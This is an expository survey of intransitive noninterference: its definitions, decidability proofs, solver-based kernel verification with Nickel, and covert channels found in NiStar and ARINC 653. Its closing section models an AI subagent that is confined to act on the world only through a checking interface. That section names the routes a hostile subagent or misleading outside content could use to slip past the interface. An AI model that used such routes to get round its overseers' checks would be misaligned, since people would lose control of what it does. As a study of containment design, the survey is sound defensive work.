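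Research on programs has a stricter requirement, called robustness: an attacker who can change untrusted inputs must learn no more about the secrets than one who only watches. The shop's program fails this requirement if customers choose the digits. A designer can relax the requirement by having a trusted part of the program check a request and endorse it (treat it as trustworthy from then on), but the guarantee then depends on that check.

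None of these methods covers an intermediary whose decisions lie outside the model. In Starlight, the user can press any key at any time, so a key sent to Low formally reveals nothing about High. But a hostile program on the high network could display a code and ask the user to type it into a low window. If the user complies, Low receives the code, yet the theorem still holds because the user might have typed the same characters anyway. The agency has the same problem with T, because the filter passes T's own actions, including any text T writes. If somebody persuades T to enter a covert employee's name in H_P, the downgrader may publish it without violating the policy.

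Designers can limit the actions available to a human intermediary, even though nobody can write a function that predicts how a person will respond to every message. For example, if a release officer can send only one of sixteen standard replies, each reply carries at most four bits, apart from what its timing reveals, no matter how badly someone has misled the officer.

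## Whether a system can be checked against such a policy

An algorithm can decide whether a machine with finitely many states is P-secure, IP-secure or TA-secure, but no algorithm can decide whether it is TO-secure or ITO-secure. Eggert and colleagues proved the result for ITO-security in 2013 and the others in 2011.

An earlier algorithm for checking IP-security, by Hadj-Alouane and colleagues, could need about 2 to the power S·2^D steps for a machine with S states and D domains. With 1,000 states and 3 domains, that number has more than 2,400 digits. Pinsky had published a much faster method in 1995, but Eggert and colleagues found an error in it. The method builds relations that are supposed to satisfy Rushby's unwinding conditions exactly when the system is IP-secure. Such relations can't exist for every IP-secure system, because satisfying those conditions also proves TA-security, and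 some IP-secure systems are not TA-secure.

### Two copies of the machine

The 2011 algorithms run two copies of the system side by side and search for a moment when the observer u can tell them apart.

For P-security, both copies start in s₀. If an action belongs to a domain that may directly influence u, both copies perform it together. Any other action happens in one copy only. The search therefore reaches exactly the pairs of states that two sequences with the same purge can lead to. If u observes different things in the two states of some pair, the machine is insecure, and the path to that pair gives two runs that demonstrate the leak. There are S² pairs to examine for each observer, and A actions to try from each pair.

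IP-security is harder to check, because whether the purge deletes an action depends on later actions. A checker can simplify the search by considering the deletion of only one action at a time. Any two sequences with the same intransitive purge are connected by a series of steps that each add or remove one action, so if u's observations differ between the two sequences, they must also differ across one of the steps.

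The other concerns the actions that follow the deleted action a. The search can ignore continuations that contain an action b by a domain that a's domain may influence. In such a continuation the purge must delete b too, because otherwise a would have a permitted route to u through b. If removing b changes what u observes, then b gives a counterexample with a shorter continuation. If removing b makes no difference, one can drop it from both runs without losing the difference that a made.

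For each observer u, each state q and each action a whose domain may not influence u, the algorithm starts one copy of the system in q and another in the state that a leads to from q. Both copies then perform the same actions, chosen only from domains that a's domain may not influence. With S states, A actions and D domains, there are up to S·A·D ways to start, and each search takes about S²·A steps.

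For TA-security, the algorithm first checks IP-security and then applies the test for swappable actions, using one copy of the machine for each order.

### Merging states

In 2013 Eggert and colleagues greatly improved these bounds by using their new unwinding conditions. Instead of examining pairs of states, the new algorithms sort states into classes that must look the same to u. For IP-security, the procedure goes through every observer u and every domain v that may not influence u:

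1. Put each state in a class of its own.
2. For every state s and every action a of v, merge the class of s with the class of the state that a leads to.
3. Whenever two states have caused a merge, apply the same action to both and merge the results. Use only actions of domains that v may not influence.
4. If a merge combines two states in which u observes different things, report a leak.

Each merge reduces the number of classes by one, so each choice of u and v requires at most S − 1 merges. The running time is therefore almost proportional to S.

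The two-bit downgrader machine, in which h sets x to 1 and d copies x into y, illustrates the algorithm. Its reachable states, written as xy, are 00, 10 and 11. With L as the observer and H as the hidden domain, the algorithm merges 00 and 10 because h leads from one to the other. Step 3 allows only L's action, since H may influence the downgrader, and L's action changes nothing, so no more states merge. The sound machine passes because L observes y, which is 0 in both merged states, but in the broken machine L observes x, which differs between them, so the first merge exposes the leak.

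The procedure also accepts the machine in which h and l set the same bit. Rushby's conditions fail for this machine unless one adds history to the state. The version for TA-security considers two hidden domains at a time and merges the state reached by a then b with the state reached by b then a.

The table gives the bounds and their values for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 3 domains, ignoring constant factors. The newer bounds also contain a factor that grows so slowly with S that it is constant in practice.

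| Property | Bound in 2011 | Steps | Bound in 2013 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-security | S²·A·D | 30 million | S·A·D | 30,000 |
| IP-security | S³·A²·D | 300 billion | S·A·D² | 90,000 |
| TA-security | S³·A³·D | 3 trillion | S·A·D³ | 270,000 |

At a billion steps per second, the check for TA-security drops from 50 minutes to less than a millisecond. The bound published in 2013 for TA-security looks slightly too low, because the algorithm also has to try pairs of actions in both orders from every state. That can add S·A²·D steps, or 300,000 in this example, which would take only 0.3 milliseconds.

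### Why TO-security is undecidable

The proof uses a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Given two numbered lists of words, the player must find a sequence of numbers that spells the same text from both lists. Suppose the first list is (1) a, (2) bb, and the second is (1) ab, (2) b. The sequence 1, 2 is a solution because both lists give abb. No algorithm can tell for every pair of lists whether a solution exists.

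Eggert and colleagues turn any such pair of lists into a finite machine that is TO-secure exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An algorithm for TO-security would therefore solve the puzzle. The machine has four domains, which one might call the Speller, the Chooser, the Clerk and the Reader:

- The Speller types letters.
- The Chooser secretly picks one of the two lists at the start, and gives the number of each word when the Speller has finished it.
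- The Clerk sees these numbers, and sees when a word is in progress, but not how many letters it has or which list it comes from. The Clerk also ends the run.
- The Reader sees nothing until the end. If all the words were correct, the Reader then sees which list the Chooser picked.

The Speller and the Chooser may influence the Clerk, and the Speller and the Clerk may influence the Reader. The Chooser may not influence the Reader directly. Under TO-security, what the Reader sees may depend on the Speller's letters and on what the Clerk saw, but on nothing else about the Chooser.

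If the puzzle has a solution, two runs, one for each list, have the same letters and numbers. The Reader can tell these runs apart although the Speller and the Clerk cannot, so the machine is not TO-secure. If the puzzle has no solution, the letters and numbers together always determine the list, so the Reader learns only what the other two could have passed on.

The machine needs little memory because it checks one word at a time, but comparing two runs is harder. In the example, the first word ends after one letter in one run and after two in the other. In harder puzzles, one run can get ahead of the other by any number of letters, so a search with a fixed amount of memory per pair of runs can't keep track of the gap. This can happen with only four domains and one fixed policy, so considering only small architectures doesn't help.

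Roscoe and Goldsmith's proposal has two versions. The one equivalent to P-security takes less computation to check than any other property in the table. No algorithm can decide the other version, which includes signals and is equivalent to ITO-security. It is still possible to prove that a particular guard is TO-secure, for instance with a suitable access table, but no program can correctly decide TO-security for every finite design.

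### Sixty-four bits

Real software has far more than 1,000 states, because each additional bit of memory can double the number. Just 64 bits, enough to hold eight characters of text, allow about 18 billion billion states. A computer that visited a billion states per second would take 585 years to visit them all, and storing one bit for each would take 2.3 million terabytes.

Some of those states may be unreachable, but an operating system has far more than 64 bits of state. Eggert and colleagues point out that one can search without storing a table of all states, which saves memory but takes more time. They also suggest representing large sets of states by formulas, as other verification tools do, but warn that nobody can predict in general how well this will perform.

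### Letting a solver look for the leak

*Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) checks unwinding conditions for operating systems by expressing them as formulas for Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a formula or shows that there are none. A developer supplies an exact description of what each system call does, the policy, and a relation for each domain that defines which states look the same to it. Z3 then searches for a violation. A violation of weak step consistency would be two states that look the same to u and to the caller before a system call but different to u after it.

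A 64-bit number is a single unknown in such a formula. If Z3 shows that no violation exists, the condition holds for every value, without testing each one. The developer also supplies an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the system can reach, so that Z3 doesn't report leaks from unreachable states. In a second stage, Nickel checks that the kernel's C code produces the same outputs as the description.

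Nickel's security property is IP-security, except that the domain of an action depends on the state, because in a kernel the same system call belongs to whichever process is running. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* that they considered TA-security but kept the older definition because it was simpler and sufficient for their systems. Those systems may well satisfy TA-security anyway. Nickel's conditions are Rushby's with some additions for the changing domains, and van der Meyden's argument applies to them directly when every action has a fixed domain.

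They applied Nickel to three systems:

| | NiStar | NiKOS | ARINC 653 interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 46 | 7 | 14 |
| Lines of policy | 26 | 14 | 33 |
| Lines describing the interface | 714 | 82 | 240 |
| Lines of other proof input | 716 | 156 | 146 |
| Lines implementing the interface | 3,155 | 343 | none |
| Time for one person to specify and verify | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Solver time on four processor cores | 72 minutes | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |

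NiStar is a kernel in which users attach secrecy labels to their data and may release only their own data. Its designers first tried to use a transitive policy. One idea was to separate the part of every system call that releases data and verify it separately, but release was so central to the kernel that they could not see how to separate it. The other was to treat every caller as if it owned all the labels. That caught many leaks, but it would have accepted a faulty system call that let one user release another's files, which an intransitive policy rules out.

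To test the method, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues deliberately put known kinds of leak into NiStar's interface, and Nickel found a counterexample every time. Several of them are easy to overlook:

- A system call numbers new threads from one shared counter, so a program can work out how many threads others have started. This is the printer's job counter again.
- A program uses up all the memory but one page, and then either takes the last page or leaves it. Another program receives one bit by trying to allocate a page.
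- A call returns "no such page" for a free page and "access denied" for one in use, which tells the caller whether somebody else has taken the page.
- A scheduler gives every thread an equal turn, so a program can slow the others down by starting many threads.

They measured the last of these by having one program record how long it waited between turns while a background program repeatedly started and killed 30 child processes. With the equal-turns scheduler, the waits rose and fell with the background activity. The waits stayed constant with NiStar's verified scheduler, in which a thread keeps the time slots assigned to it.

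NiStar's design also closes a leak in HiStar, the research kernel that inspired it. In HiStar, a thread that can write to a container can delete an object in it, even without permission to write to the object itself. Anyone who can read the object then learns one bit by checking whether it still exists. NiStar requires permission to write to both the container and the object. The disadvantage is that users can create objects that nobody else can delete, although these still count against their creator's quota.

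The scheduler experiment measures waits in time slots, not seconds. Nickel does not cover physical timing, sound or power use, and it assumes that one processor handles one system call at a time. Start-up code and some connecting code remain unverified. The project at Trustworthy Systems set out to close that gap by verifying initialisation too.

### Flaws in an aviation standard

ARINC 653 is an industrial standard for operating systems in aircraft. It divides a computer into partitions, which exchange messages only through channels that engineers configure in advance. The policy lets one partition influence another only through a transmitter.

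Yongwang Zhao and three co-authors analyzed this interface in *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication* (2015) and were the first to find three covert channels in it. Some operations did not check whether the calling partition had permission, identifiers came from a pool that all partitions shared, and error codes revealed information about other partitions. Nickel later found the same three channels in the standard's pseudocode, and the verification succeeded once Nickel's developers had fixed them.

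In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) went further and modelled a major part of the standard in Isabelle/HOL, including start-up, scheduling, partition and process management, and communication. Through their proofs and a code review, they found six flaws that can leak information, some in the standard and some in implementations. They examined the kernels VxWorks 653, XtratuM and POK.

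Flaws in the standard are more serious than flaws in a kernel. A programmer can repair a faulty kernel, but if the standard requires a revealing error code, every kernel that follows it will leak information. Testing a kernel against the standard would not find the problem, because the kernel would comply.

The best-known verified kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Zhao, its developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 by testing and 144 while verifying it in Isabelle/HOL. They have also proved that seL4 satisfies a variant of noninterference relative to a given access-control policy.

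### Where the effort goes

Verification used to require experts to invent the unwinding relations and then guide a theorem prover through the proof. Nickel removes the need to guide the prover. Several researchers took about six months to build NiStar, and one of them spent six weeks specifying and verifying it. Most of that effort went into working out which parts of the state each domain can observe, which got harder as the kernel grew. Nickel's counterexamples helped because each one showed which condition had failed and in which system call.

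Nobody has to trust the relations or invariants, because Z3 rejects the proof if one is wrong. If the conditions hold, the system satisfies the policy no matter where the relations and invariants came from. An engineer can therefore take suggestions from a colleague, a search program or an AI model without weakening the result. This makes the most laborious part of the proof a good candidate for automation, and making relations easier to find would reduce the work of the whole proof.

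An error in the policy, by contrast, can let a leaky system pass. Nickel's policies are 14 to 33 lines long, so people can read them carefully, but a short policy can still permit too much. The NiKOS policy, for example, has arrows in both directions between the scheduler and each process, and none between ordinary processes. On a single processor, a second process can run only after the scheduler has switched to it, and the switch counts as an action of the scheduler. The intransitive purge for the second process therefore keeps everything the first one did. Taken literally, the definition would even accept a counter that both processes share.

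Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that this policy can hide covert channels. One remedy is to prove von Oheimb's noninfluence, which requires checking and trusting the relations too. Each process's relation then becomes part of the specification and shows exactly what that process can see, but readers have much more to review. Another remedy is to divide the processes into smaller domains.

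They built a second version of the kernel, NiKOS+, in which no arrows lead into the scheduler. A process may influence only its descendants, and the scheduler follows a table that changes only in the part reserved for those descendants. Sibling processes therefore have no intermediary through which to communicate.

Their ARINC 653 policy has a similar weakness. It treats the transmitter as one domain, so the check cannot detect a fault that mixes up messages from different ports. They recommend giving each port its own domain, much as giving each file its own downgrader catches the first of Roscoe and Goldsmith's bugs. Before relying on such a proof, it helps to check how often the intermediary acts, because IP-security forbids very little if the intermediary acts between any two steps that matter.

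### Policies that forbid passing things on

The same arrows can have a different meaning, as in the "nontransitive" policies that Lu and Zhang (2020) study in *Nontransitive Security Types for Coarse-grained Information Flow Control*. With A ↝ B ↝ C and no arrow from A to C, nothing from A may reach C, directly or through B. A social network user may want this when friends can see a photo but friends of friends can't. B must then keep A's information private, rather than decide what to release as a trusted intermediary would.

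*Nontransitive Policies Transpiled* (Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2021) illustrates the difference with three program components. Alice gives Bob a value, which he stores next to his own, and Bob can send either to Charlie. A nontransitive policy lets him send only his own value, whereas IP-security lets him send both because he acts after receiving Alice's.

For a program that runs once and stops, the formal condition requires the final values of a component's variables to depend only on the initial values in components with an arrow to it. This closely resembles P-security, with initial values in place of actions.

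Ahmadpanah and colleagues proved that one can translate every policy of this kind into an ordinary transitive one. Each component receives two labels, one for the data it starts with and one for the data it ends with. The starting label contains just the component's own name, and the final label contains the names of all components that may influence it:

| | Label at the start | Label at the end |
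|---|---|---|
| Alice | {A} | {A} |
| Bob | {B} | {A, B} |
| Charlie | {C} | {B, C} |

Data may flow from one label to another if the first set is contained in the second. Alice's value may therefore end up with Bob but not with Charlie, because {B, C} does not contain A. Set containment is transitive, so this is an ordinary transitive policy.

The program needs a small change to fit these labels. The changed program copies the starting values into temporary variables, runs as before on those, and copies the results into separate variables that hold the final values. The original program satisfies the nontransitive policy exactly when the changed program satisfies the transitive one.

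Bob's two labels correspond to B1 and B2, the isolated halves into which Rushby split B in 1992 to make sense of P-security for such a policy.

After the translation, engineers can use existing tools for transitive policies. Ahmadpanah and colleagues tested four small Java programs with JOANA, which analyses the program text instead of exploring states. In one, a client program asks a bank for a customer's balance and writes the customer's number to a log only if the balance is positive. Anyone who reads the log can tell that the customers listed have positive balances, even though no statement copies a balance to it. JOANA reported this leak and accepted a changed version that writes the same entry for every customer.

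Analysing a program's text avoids the 64-bit problem, but it can reject programs that are secure. Suppose Bob sends Charlie Alice's value and immediately overwrites it with his own. Nothing has leaked, since only final values count. Lu and Zhang's method rejects this program because it ignores statement order, while a method that considers the order accepts it.

The standard form of JOANA also has to store every possible set of names, which means 8 sets for three components and more than a million for twenty. To avoid this, Ahmadpanah and colleagues give a second translation that keeps only the labels it needs. The number of labels then grows at most with the square of the number of components.

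## Whether the guarantee survives nondeterminism and changing policies

Every definition from P-security to IP-security assumes that an action in a given state has exactly one result and that the policy never changes. Real systems violate both assumptions. Networks lose packets, encryption devices use random numbers, and administrators grant and revoke permissions while the system runs.

### The refinement paradox

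In a nondeterministic machine, the same action in the same state can have several results. The obvious way to extend noninterference to such machines is to require that the set of things L might see does not depend on what H has done.

Suppose the policy has no arrow from H to L. H's action h sets a bit x to 1. L's action l sets another bit y, which L observes, to either 0 or 1. Both values are possible whether or not H has acted, so L can deduce nothing about x, and the machine counts as secure. A programmer then implements the design so that l copies x into y. The design allows everything the program does, so the implementation is correct, but L can now read H's bit.

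A refinement is a step that removes some of a design's permitted behaviours. It can make a secure design insecure, a problem known as the refinement paradox. In the extreme case, a process that may behave arbitrarily passes the security comparison because everything is always possible, yet every insecure system is a refinement of it. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (2003) cites Roscoe's view that it would take a "high order of sophistry" to call such a process secure.

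The paradox arises because nondeterminism can represent two different things. The value of y may come from a physical coin toss, which leaves the programmer no choice, or the designer may have left it open for someone to settle later, perhaps in a way that helps H. Lowe (2004) credits Roscoe with distinguishing the threat of L spying on H without H's knowledge from the threat of H being a "mole" who sends L information in a prearranged code. A mole can use the program that copies x into y to send L a bit.

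Roscoe's answer was to require determinism. Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, in *Non-interference through Determinism*, defined security properties that survive refinement. Roscoe (2006) describes the test, which is the one with the process Chaos that he and Goldsmith also used for intransitive policies. Refinement can only remove possibilities, so it changes nothing for L if L never faces more than one. However, the test rejects the machine above even if y really does come from a coin toss.

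Another remedy is to add a domain for the source of the nondeterminism. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* points out that this often makes it possible to represent nondeterminism in a deterministic machine. Here a domain Coin would perform the actions "heads" and "tails", and the policy would include Coin ↝ L. A program that copied x into y would then violate the policy, because L's observation would depend on h.

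### Comparing sets of views

Engelhardt and colleagues keep the nondeterminism in the machine and generalise TA-security. Write views(α, u) for the set of views that u may have after the actions α, where a view records all of u's own actions and observations. A machine is nTA-secure if, for every domain u and all sequences α and β,

ta(α, u) = ta(β, u) implies views(α, u) = views(β, u).

In a deterministic machine each set has one member, and the condition is TA-security again.

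The definition has to compare whole views. Suppose L's first action displays 1 or 2 at random, and its second displays the same number if H acted before the first, and the other number otherwise. L's final observation can be 1 or 2 whether or not H acted, so a definition that compared only final observations would count this machine as secure. But L can tell whether H acted by comparing the two numbers. Engelhardt and colleagues criticise von Oheimb's nondeterministic version for relying on final observations.

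Even with views, the definition limits only what L can deduce, so H may still be able to influence what L sees. In another of their examples, L's first action secretly puts the machine into one of two states. In the first state, L's next action displays 1, or 0 if H has acted in the meantime. In the second, it displays 0 or 1 at random, whatever H does. L might see either number whether or not H acts, so L can deduce nothing with certainty and the machine is nTA-secure. But if all the random choices are fair coin tosses, H can raise the chance of a 0 from 25% to 75% by acting. A mole could send a message this way by repeating the procedure. The remedy, called persistence, is to require security from every reachable state, as if the machine had started there. The machine fails this stricter test because H's action determines what L sees when the machine starts from the first of the two states.

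### Attackers who compare notes

A nondeterministic machine can also protect a secret from each of two attackers but not from both together. Suppose H, L1 and L2 must not influence one another, and L1 and L2 each receive a random bit. The bits are equal if H has not acted and different if H has. Each attacker sees only a random bit, but together they learn whether H acted. A policy cannot stop L1 and L2 from talking outside the system, but it should still protect H from them. A deterministic machine that is TA-secure does not have this problem, because what each attacker sees depends only on what that attacker may know.

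Engelhardt and colleagues give two definitions for groups of attackers. The first covers attackers who pool their views after the run, such as customers of a cloud server who get their results only when the computation finishes. The second covers attackers who share everything at each step and so also know the order in which they acted. The record ta for such a group grows whenever a domain that may influence any member acts.

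Sharing at each step looks like the more dangerous attack, but neither definition implies the other. In one machine, two isolated domains each act once and see a bit:

| Order of actions | Possible pairs of bits (first domain, second domain) |
|---|---|
| First domain, then second | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| Second domain, then first | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

If the domains pool their observations afterwards and find (1, 0), they learn that the first domain acted first, which the policy gives them no way to know. The machine is therefore insecure under the definition for later pooling. It is secure under the other definition, because attackers who share at each step know the order anyway.

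In a second machine, L2's action may change L1's screen at once. If it doesn't, a later action by H may. Attackers in constant contact can tell that H has acted when the screen changes without either of them doing anything. They cannot tell this if they talk only afterwards, because they don't know when the screen changed.

There are three definitions, one for single domains and two for groups, and each has a persistent version. For deterministic machines, all six are the same as TA-security.

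One set of unwinding conditions is enough to prove all six, although some secure machines do not meet it. Output consistency and local respect are unchanged. Weak step consistency now requires that if two states look the same to every member of a group and to dom(a), then for every result of a in one state, some result of a in the other looks the same to the whole group. The machine with the two random bits fails this condition because each attacker has a matching result, but no single result matches for both.

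### A static check for random systems

For some systems, checking the access table is enough to show that the guarantee holds. Engelhardt and colleagues assume that the state consists of named locations and that every random choice belongs to one location. The available choices depend only on the action and that location's current value, and choices at different locations are independent. Rushby's reference monitor assumptions still apply, except that a location's new value may also depend on the choice made there and on choices at locations the acting domain can read. If the policy includes u ↝ v whenever u may alter a location that v may observe, the machine satisfies all six definitions.

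Their example is a channel that can lose messages. A sender puts messages into an input queue, the channel moves each one to an output queue or drops it, and a receiver collects messages from the output queue.

| | May observe | May alter |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | its own memory | its own memory, input queue |
| Channel | both queues | both queues |
| Receiver | output queue, its own memory | output queue, its own memory |

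The only random choice is whether the output queue drops a message. The table requires arrows from the sender to the channel and in both directions between the channel and the receiver, but none from the sender to the receiver. The sender can therefore influence the receiver only through the channel, however many messages get lost.

These results don't remove the refinement paradox. The machine that sets y to 0 or 1 satisfies all six definitions, so engineers have to check the finished program again. The copying program would fail that check, because l would have to read x. The definitions also compare which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. They would accept a machine in which L sees the value 1 in 99% of runs if H has acted and in 1% of runs otherwise. This limitation matters for language models, which usually sample their output.

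Engelhardt and colleagues also mention that random results may need protection. For example, suppose H can generate a random key, and L's next action displays that key if H has generated it and some other random number if not. L's possible views are the same in both cases, so the machine is nTA-secure even though L can read the key. TO-security and ITO-security track observations, but in 2012 nobody had worked out how to extend them to nondeterministic machines.

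*Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes* (Noce, 2014) defines noninterference for CSP, including under intransitive policies. Noce requires such a definition to rest on a precise theory of nondeterminism and to be at least as strict as the classical definition for deterministic machines. His definition is equivalent to the classical one on those machines, while McCullough's earlier generalized noninterference is weaker. But Noce takes the classical definition from Rushby, whose version for intransitive policies is IP-security, so the register that reveals which laboratory wrote first should also satisfy Noce's definition.

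### When a permission reveals who changed it

A changing policy causes problems even in a deterministic machine. Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke (2012), in *Noninterference with Local Policies*, give the example of a user who wants to keep a web browser and a messaging program apart while visiting a bank's site, but not while reading the news. They give each state of the machine its own policy, called a local policy.

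Suppose an administrator P controls whether A may influence B. P's action p grants A permission. A's action a writes 1 to a bit that B observes if A has permission at that moment, and otherwise does nothing. The policy has no arrows from P to anyone, so nobody may learn what P does. A affects B only when it has permission, so the machine obeys the current policy at every step. But if B sees a 1, B knows that P has acted.

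The same thing happens in reverse if A has permission at the start and p revokes it. B then learns from a 1 that P had not acted before A did.

Researchers have proposed four definitions that treat these cases differently. Leslie, in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference* (2006), adapts the intransitive purge by applying to each action the arrows in force when it happened. If the purge deletes an action that changed the policy, the new policy still applies to the actions that follow. The definition requires that u observe the same thing after the original sequence as after the purged one.

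Eggert and colleagues changed that rule in 2012. Under their definition, i-security, deleting an action must not change what u observes if the action has no permitted route to u in the actual run. Their purge therefore evaluates the remaining actions as if the deleted one had never happened. The condition must hold from every state, not just the initial one.

The other two definitions, from *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, generalise TA-security. The permissive one builds the same record as ta but checks the arrow at the moment of each action:

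- ta◇(αa, u) = (ta◇(α, u), ta◇(α, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) ↝ u holds after α.
- ta◇(αa, u) = ta◇(α, u) otherwise.

Under the prohibitive definition, written ta□, the action transmits information only if dom(a) and u could also tell, by pooling what they may know, that the arrow is there. This seems circular, because what they may know depends on the record that the rule defines. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* resolves this by treating two runs as indistinguishable only where local respect and weak step consistency, adapted to changing policies, require it.

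The table shows the verdicts on four versions of the example. In the last two, the policy also has a permanent arrow P ↝ A, so A is allowed to know what P has done.

| What p does | Who may know | Leslie | i-security | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants A's permission | nobody | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Revokes it | nobody | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Grants it | A | passes | passes | passes | passes |
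| Revokes it | A | passes | fails | passes | passes |

For the secret grant, Leslie's purge deletes p from the sequence p a but keeps a, because A had permission at the time. B sees 1 after p a and 0 after a, so the machine fails. For the secret revocation, the purge deletes p and then deletes a, because A no longer had permission. B sees 0 both after p a and at the start, so the machine passes even though B can learn something about P. I-security compares p a with a and correctly rejects the machine.

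However, i-security also rejects the system in which A may know about the revocation. After p, there is no route from A to B, so the definition again deletes p and compares the sequence p a with a. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* argues that this system is secure because, as long as A has permission, A may know that P has not revoked it and may tell B.

The permissive definition accepts all four versions. It treats an arrow as a permission that nothing else in the policy can override, so if A may influence B at that moment, B may learn that A has acted and anything that follows from that. The prohibitive definition gives priority to the missing arrow from P to B. As the table shows, it rejects both versions that reveal P's secret actions and accepts both in which A may pass the information on, which is a practical reason to prefer it for secrecy.

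The two readings agree if the policy is "local" in a second sense of the word, meaning that any two domains can always work out together whether one may influence the other. This holds if every sender knows where it may send, or if every receiver knows who may send to it. If the policy is not local, some machine passes under one reading and fails under the other, leaving aside arrows from domains that never act.

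Oddly, adding an arrow can also make a secure system insecure under the permissive reading. Two runs whose records used to differ can have the same record under the new policy, and the definition then requires their observations to be equal. Under the prohibitive reading, extra permissions never cause a failure. The paper leaves open whether any realistic system needs the permissive reading.

Checking can also become much harder. Deciding i-security is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The unwinding conditions that Eggert and colleagues found need a separate relation for each set of domains, which means 8 relations for 3 domains and about a billion for 30. The problem is manageable if there are few domains, and easy if the policy is "uniform", meaning that each domain may know which domains can currently influence it. If the policy is uniform, a polynomial-time algorithm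 can check the system, and Leslie's definition and i-security are equivalent. The 2016 paper left open whether any algorithm can decide the permissive and prohibitive definitions, even for finite machines and policies.

### Granting a permission during a run

Rushby's theorem about access tables assumed that the table never changes. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* extends it to tables that depend on the state. Besides updated versions of the reference monitor assumptions and of the condition that links the table to the policy's arrows, it requires that:

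- an action can make a location newly readable to someone only if the acting domain can already read it;
- the locations that u can alter and v can observe depend only on what u and v can see.

A machine that meets these conditions is secure under both readings.

The paper applies this to a simplified version of Flume, a research operating system. Each process has a set of secrecy tags, and process p may influence process q exactly when q has all of p's tags. A process can create tags, and it needs one capability to add a tag to its own set and another to remove that tag. It can send messages and capabilities only to processes it may currently influence.

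In one example, three processes called Manager, Helper and Network start without tags. Manager creates a tag t, keeps the capability to remove it, and sends Helper the capability to add it. Network never has any tags.

| Step | Manager's tags | Helper's tags | May influence Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | Manager, Helper |
| Helper adds t | none | t | Manager |
| Manager adds t | t | t | neither |
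| Manager removes t | none | t | Manager |

Helper can send Manager a message after the third step, and Manager can forward it after the fourth. Helper cannot remove t, so Manager becomes the intermediary between Helper and Network during the run. The policy is local because each process can read its own tags, so two processes can together determine whether one may influence the other.

Small details of the design prevent leaks. If Manager tries to send a message without permission, nothing happens and Manager gets no error message, because an error would reveal something about the receiver's tags. Each tag's name includes the name of its creator, so processes cannot learn about each other by trying to create the same tag. The model also omits Flume's global set of capabilities, because one process could add a capability to that set and another could test whether it was there.

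The theorem guarantees that the system obeys whatever policy is in force, but it doesn't establish which policies the processes can bring about. Before adding t, Helper could have sent Network the capability to add it. Network could then have added t and received messages directly from Helper, without violating the policy in force at the time. If Manager must remain the only route, engineers need a separate proof that Network can never obtain that capability.

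Researchers also disagree about whether Manager may forward the message at all. After Helper has added t, Helper ↝ Manager and Manager ↝ Network never hold at the same time. The 2016 definitions allow forwarding because each step was permitted when it happened. According to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, definitions by Askarov and Chong would forbid it, since Network learns something new about Helper while the current policy has no arrow from Helper to Network. The 2016 definitions suit an intermediary whose job is to collect information and release it later, but not an administrator who expects that removing an arrow will also stop the spread of information that has already passed along it.

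### Creating a component

Flume processes can also create new processes. The simplified model leaves this out because its set of domains is fixed. The paper says that the model cannot represent this directly and suggests extending the theory.

A partial solution is to list the possible new components in advance. Leslie wanted to cover systems whose users choose at run time which domains are active, and one can treat creating a component as activating an existing domain. Suppose P can create a component C that may influence B. The model includes C from the start, but C's actions have no effect until P performs the action "create", which also adds the arrow C ↝ B. C can almost certainly detect that it has been created, so the policy should include P ↝ C. The example then matches the case in which A may know about the grant, with C in place of A, and all four definitions accept it. Without P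 ↝ C, it matches the secret grant, which only the permissive definition accepts.

If P can later shut C down, B learns from C's output that P had not yet done so. With P ↝ C, this is the revocation that A may know about. The other three definitions accept it, but i-security rejects it.

The reserved places can leak information. If two parents draw on a common pool, each can use up the remaining places and so learn how many components the other has created. Giving each parent its own places avoids this but requires many domains. If every component may create ten others for three generations, a single parent needs 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 reserved domains. For a policy that is not uniform, the general method for i-security would then need 2¹¹¹⁰ relations, a number with 335 digits.

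Letting a new component take the place of one that has ended reduces the number of domains needed, but it weakens the guarantee because the model treats both components as the same domain. Every policy allows a domain to influence itself, so a system can satisfy the definitions even if the new component can read secrets its predecessor left in memory. A separate proof would have to show that the system erases them.

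If the number of new components is unlimited, no finite list can include them all. The record ta would probably still make sense with infinitely many domains, because each run contains only finitely many actions. But the algorithms for checking a finite machine would no longer apply, and engineers would need a proof that covers every possible new component.

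## Stating that a subagent acts on the world only through its interface

AI agents often hand part of a task to a subagent (S), and developers may want the subagent to act on the outside world (W) only through an interface (I) that can check or refuse each request. The outside world includes other computers, bank accounts and people. The policy is S ↝ I ↝ W with no arrow from S to W, the same shape as H ↝ D ↝ L.

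The derivations below use the definitions of intransitive noninterference for a new purpose and do not come from the published papers.

The machine in this model is the platform the subagent runs on, including the request queue, the mechanism that carries out requests, and whatever W can observe. The subagent's own program is outside the machine and only chooses S's actions. Since the definitions cover every sequence of actions, a proof holds for any subagent, however capable or hostile, including a language model that picks its outputs partly at random. If a person or a language model decides what to approve, one can likewise treat those decisions as actions of I.

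### Arrows in the other direction

With only these arrows, S could never find out what happened to its requests. Most designs need some of the following as well:

| Arrow | Purpose | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| I ↝ S | S receives results and refusals | S may learn anything that I could know |
| W ↝ I | I checks the state of the world before deciding | Hostile content from outside can mislead I |
| W ↝ S | S reads files or web pages directly | Reading may itself affect W |
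| S ↝ P | S reports to its parent P, the agent that started it | P may act on W on S's behalf |

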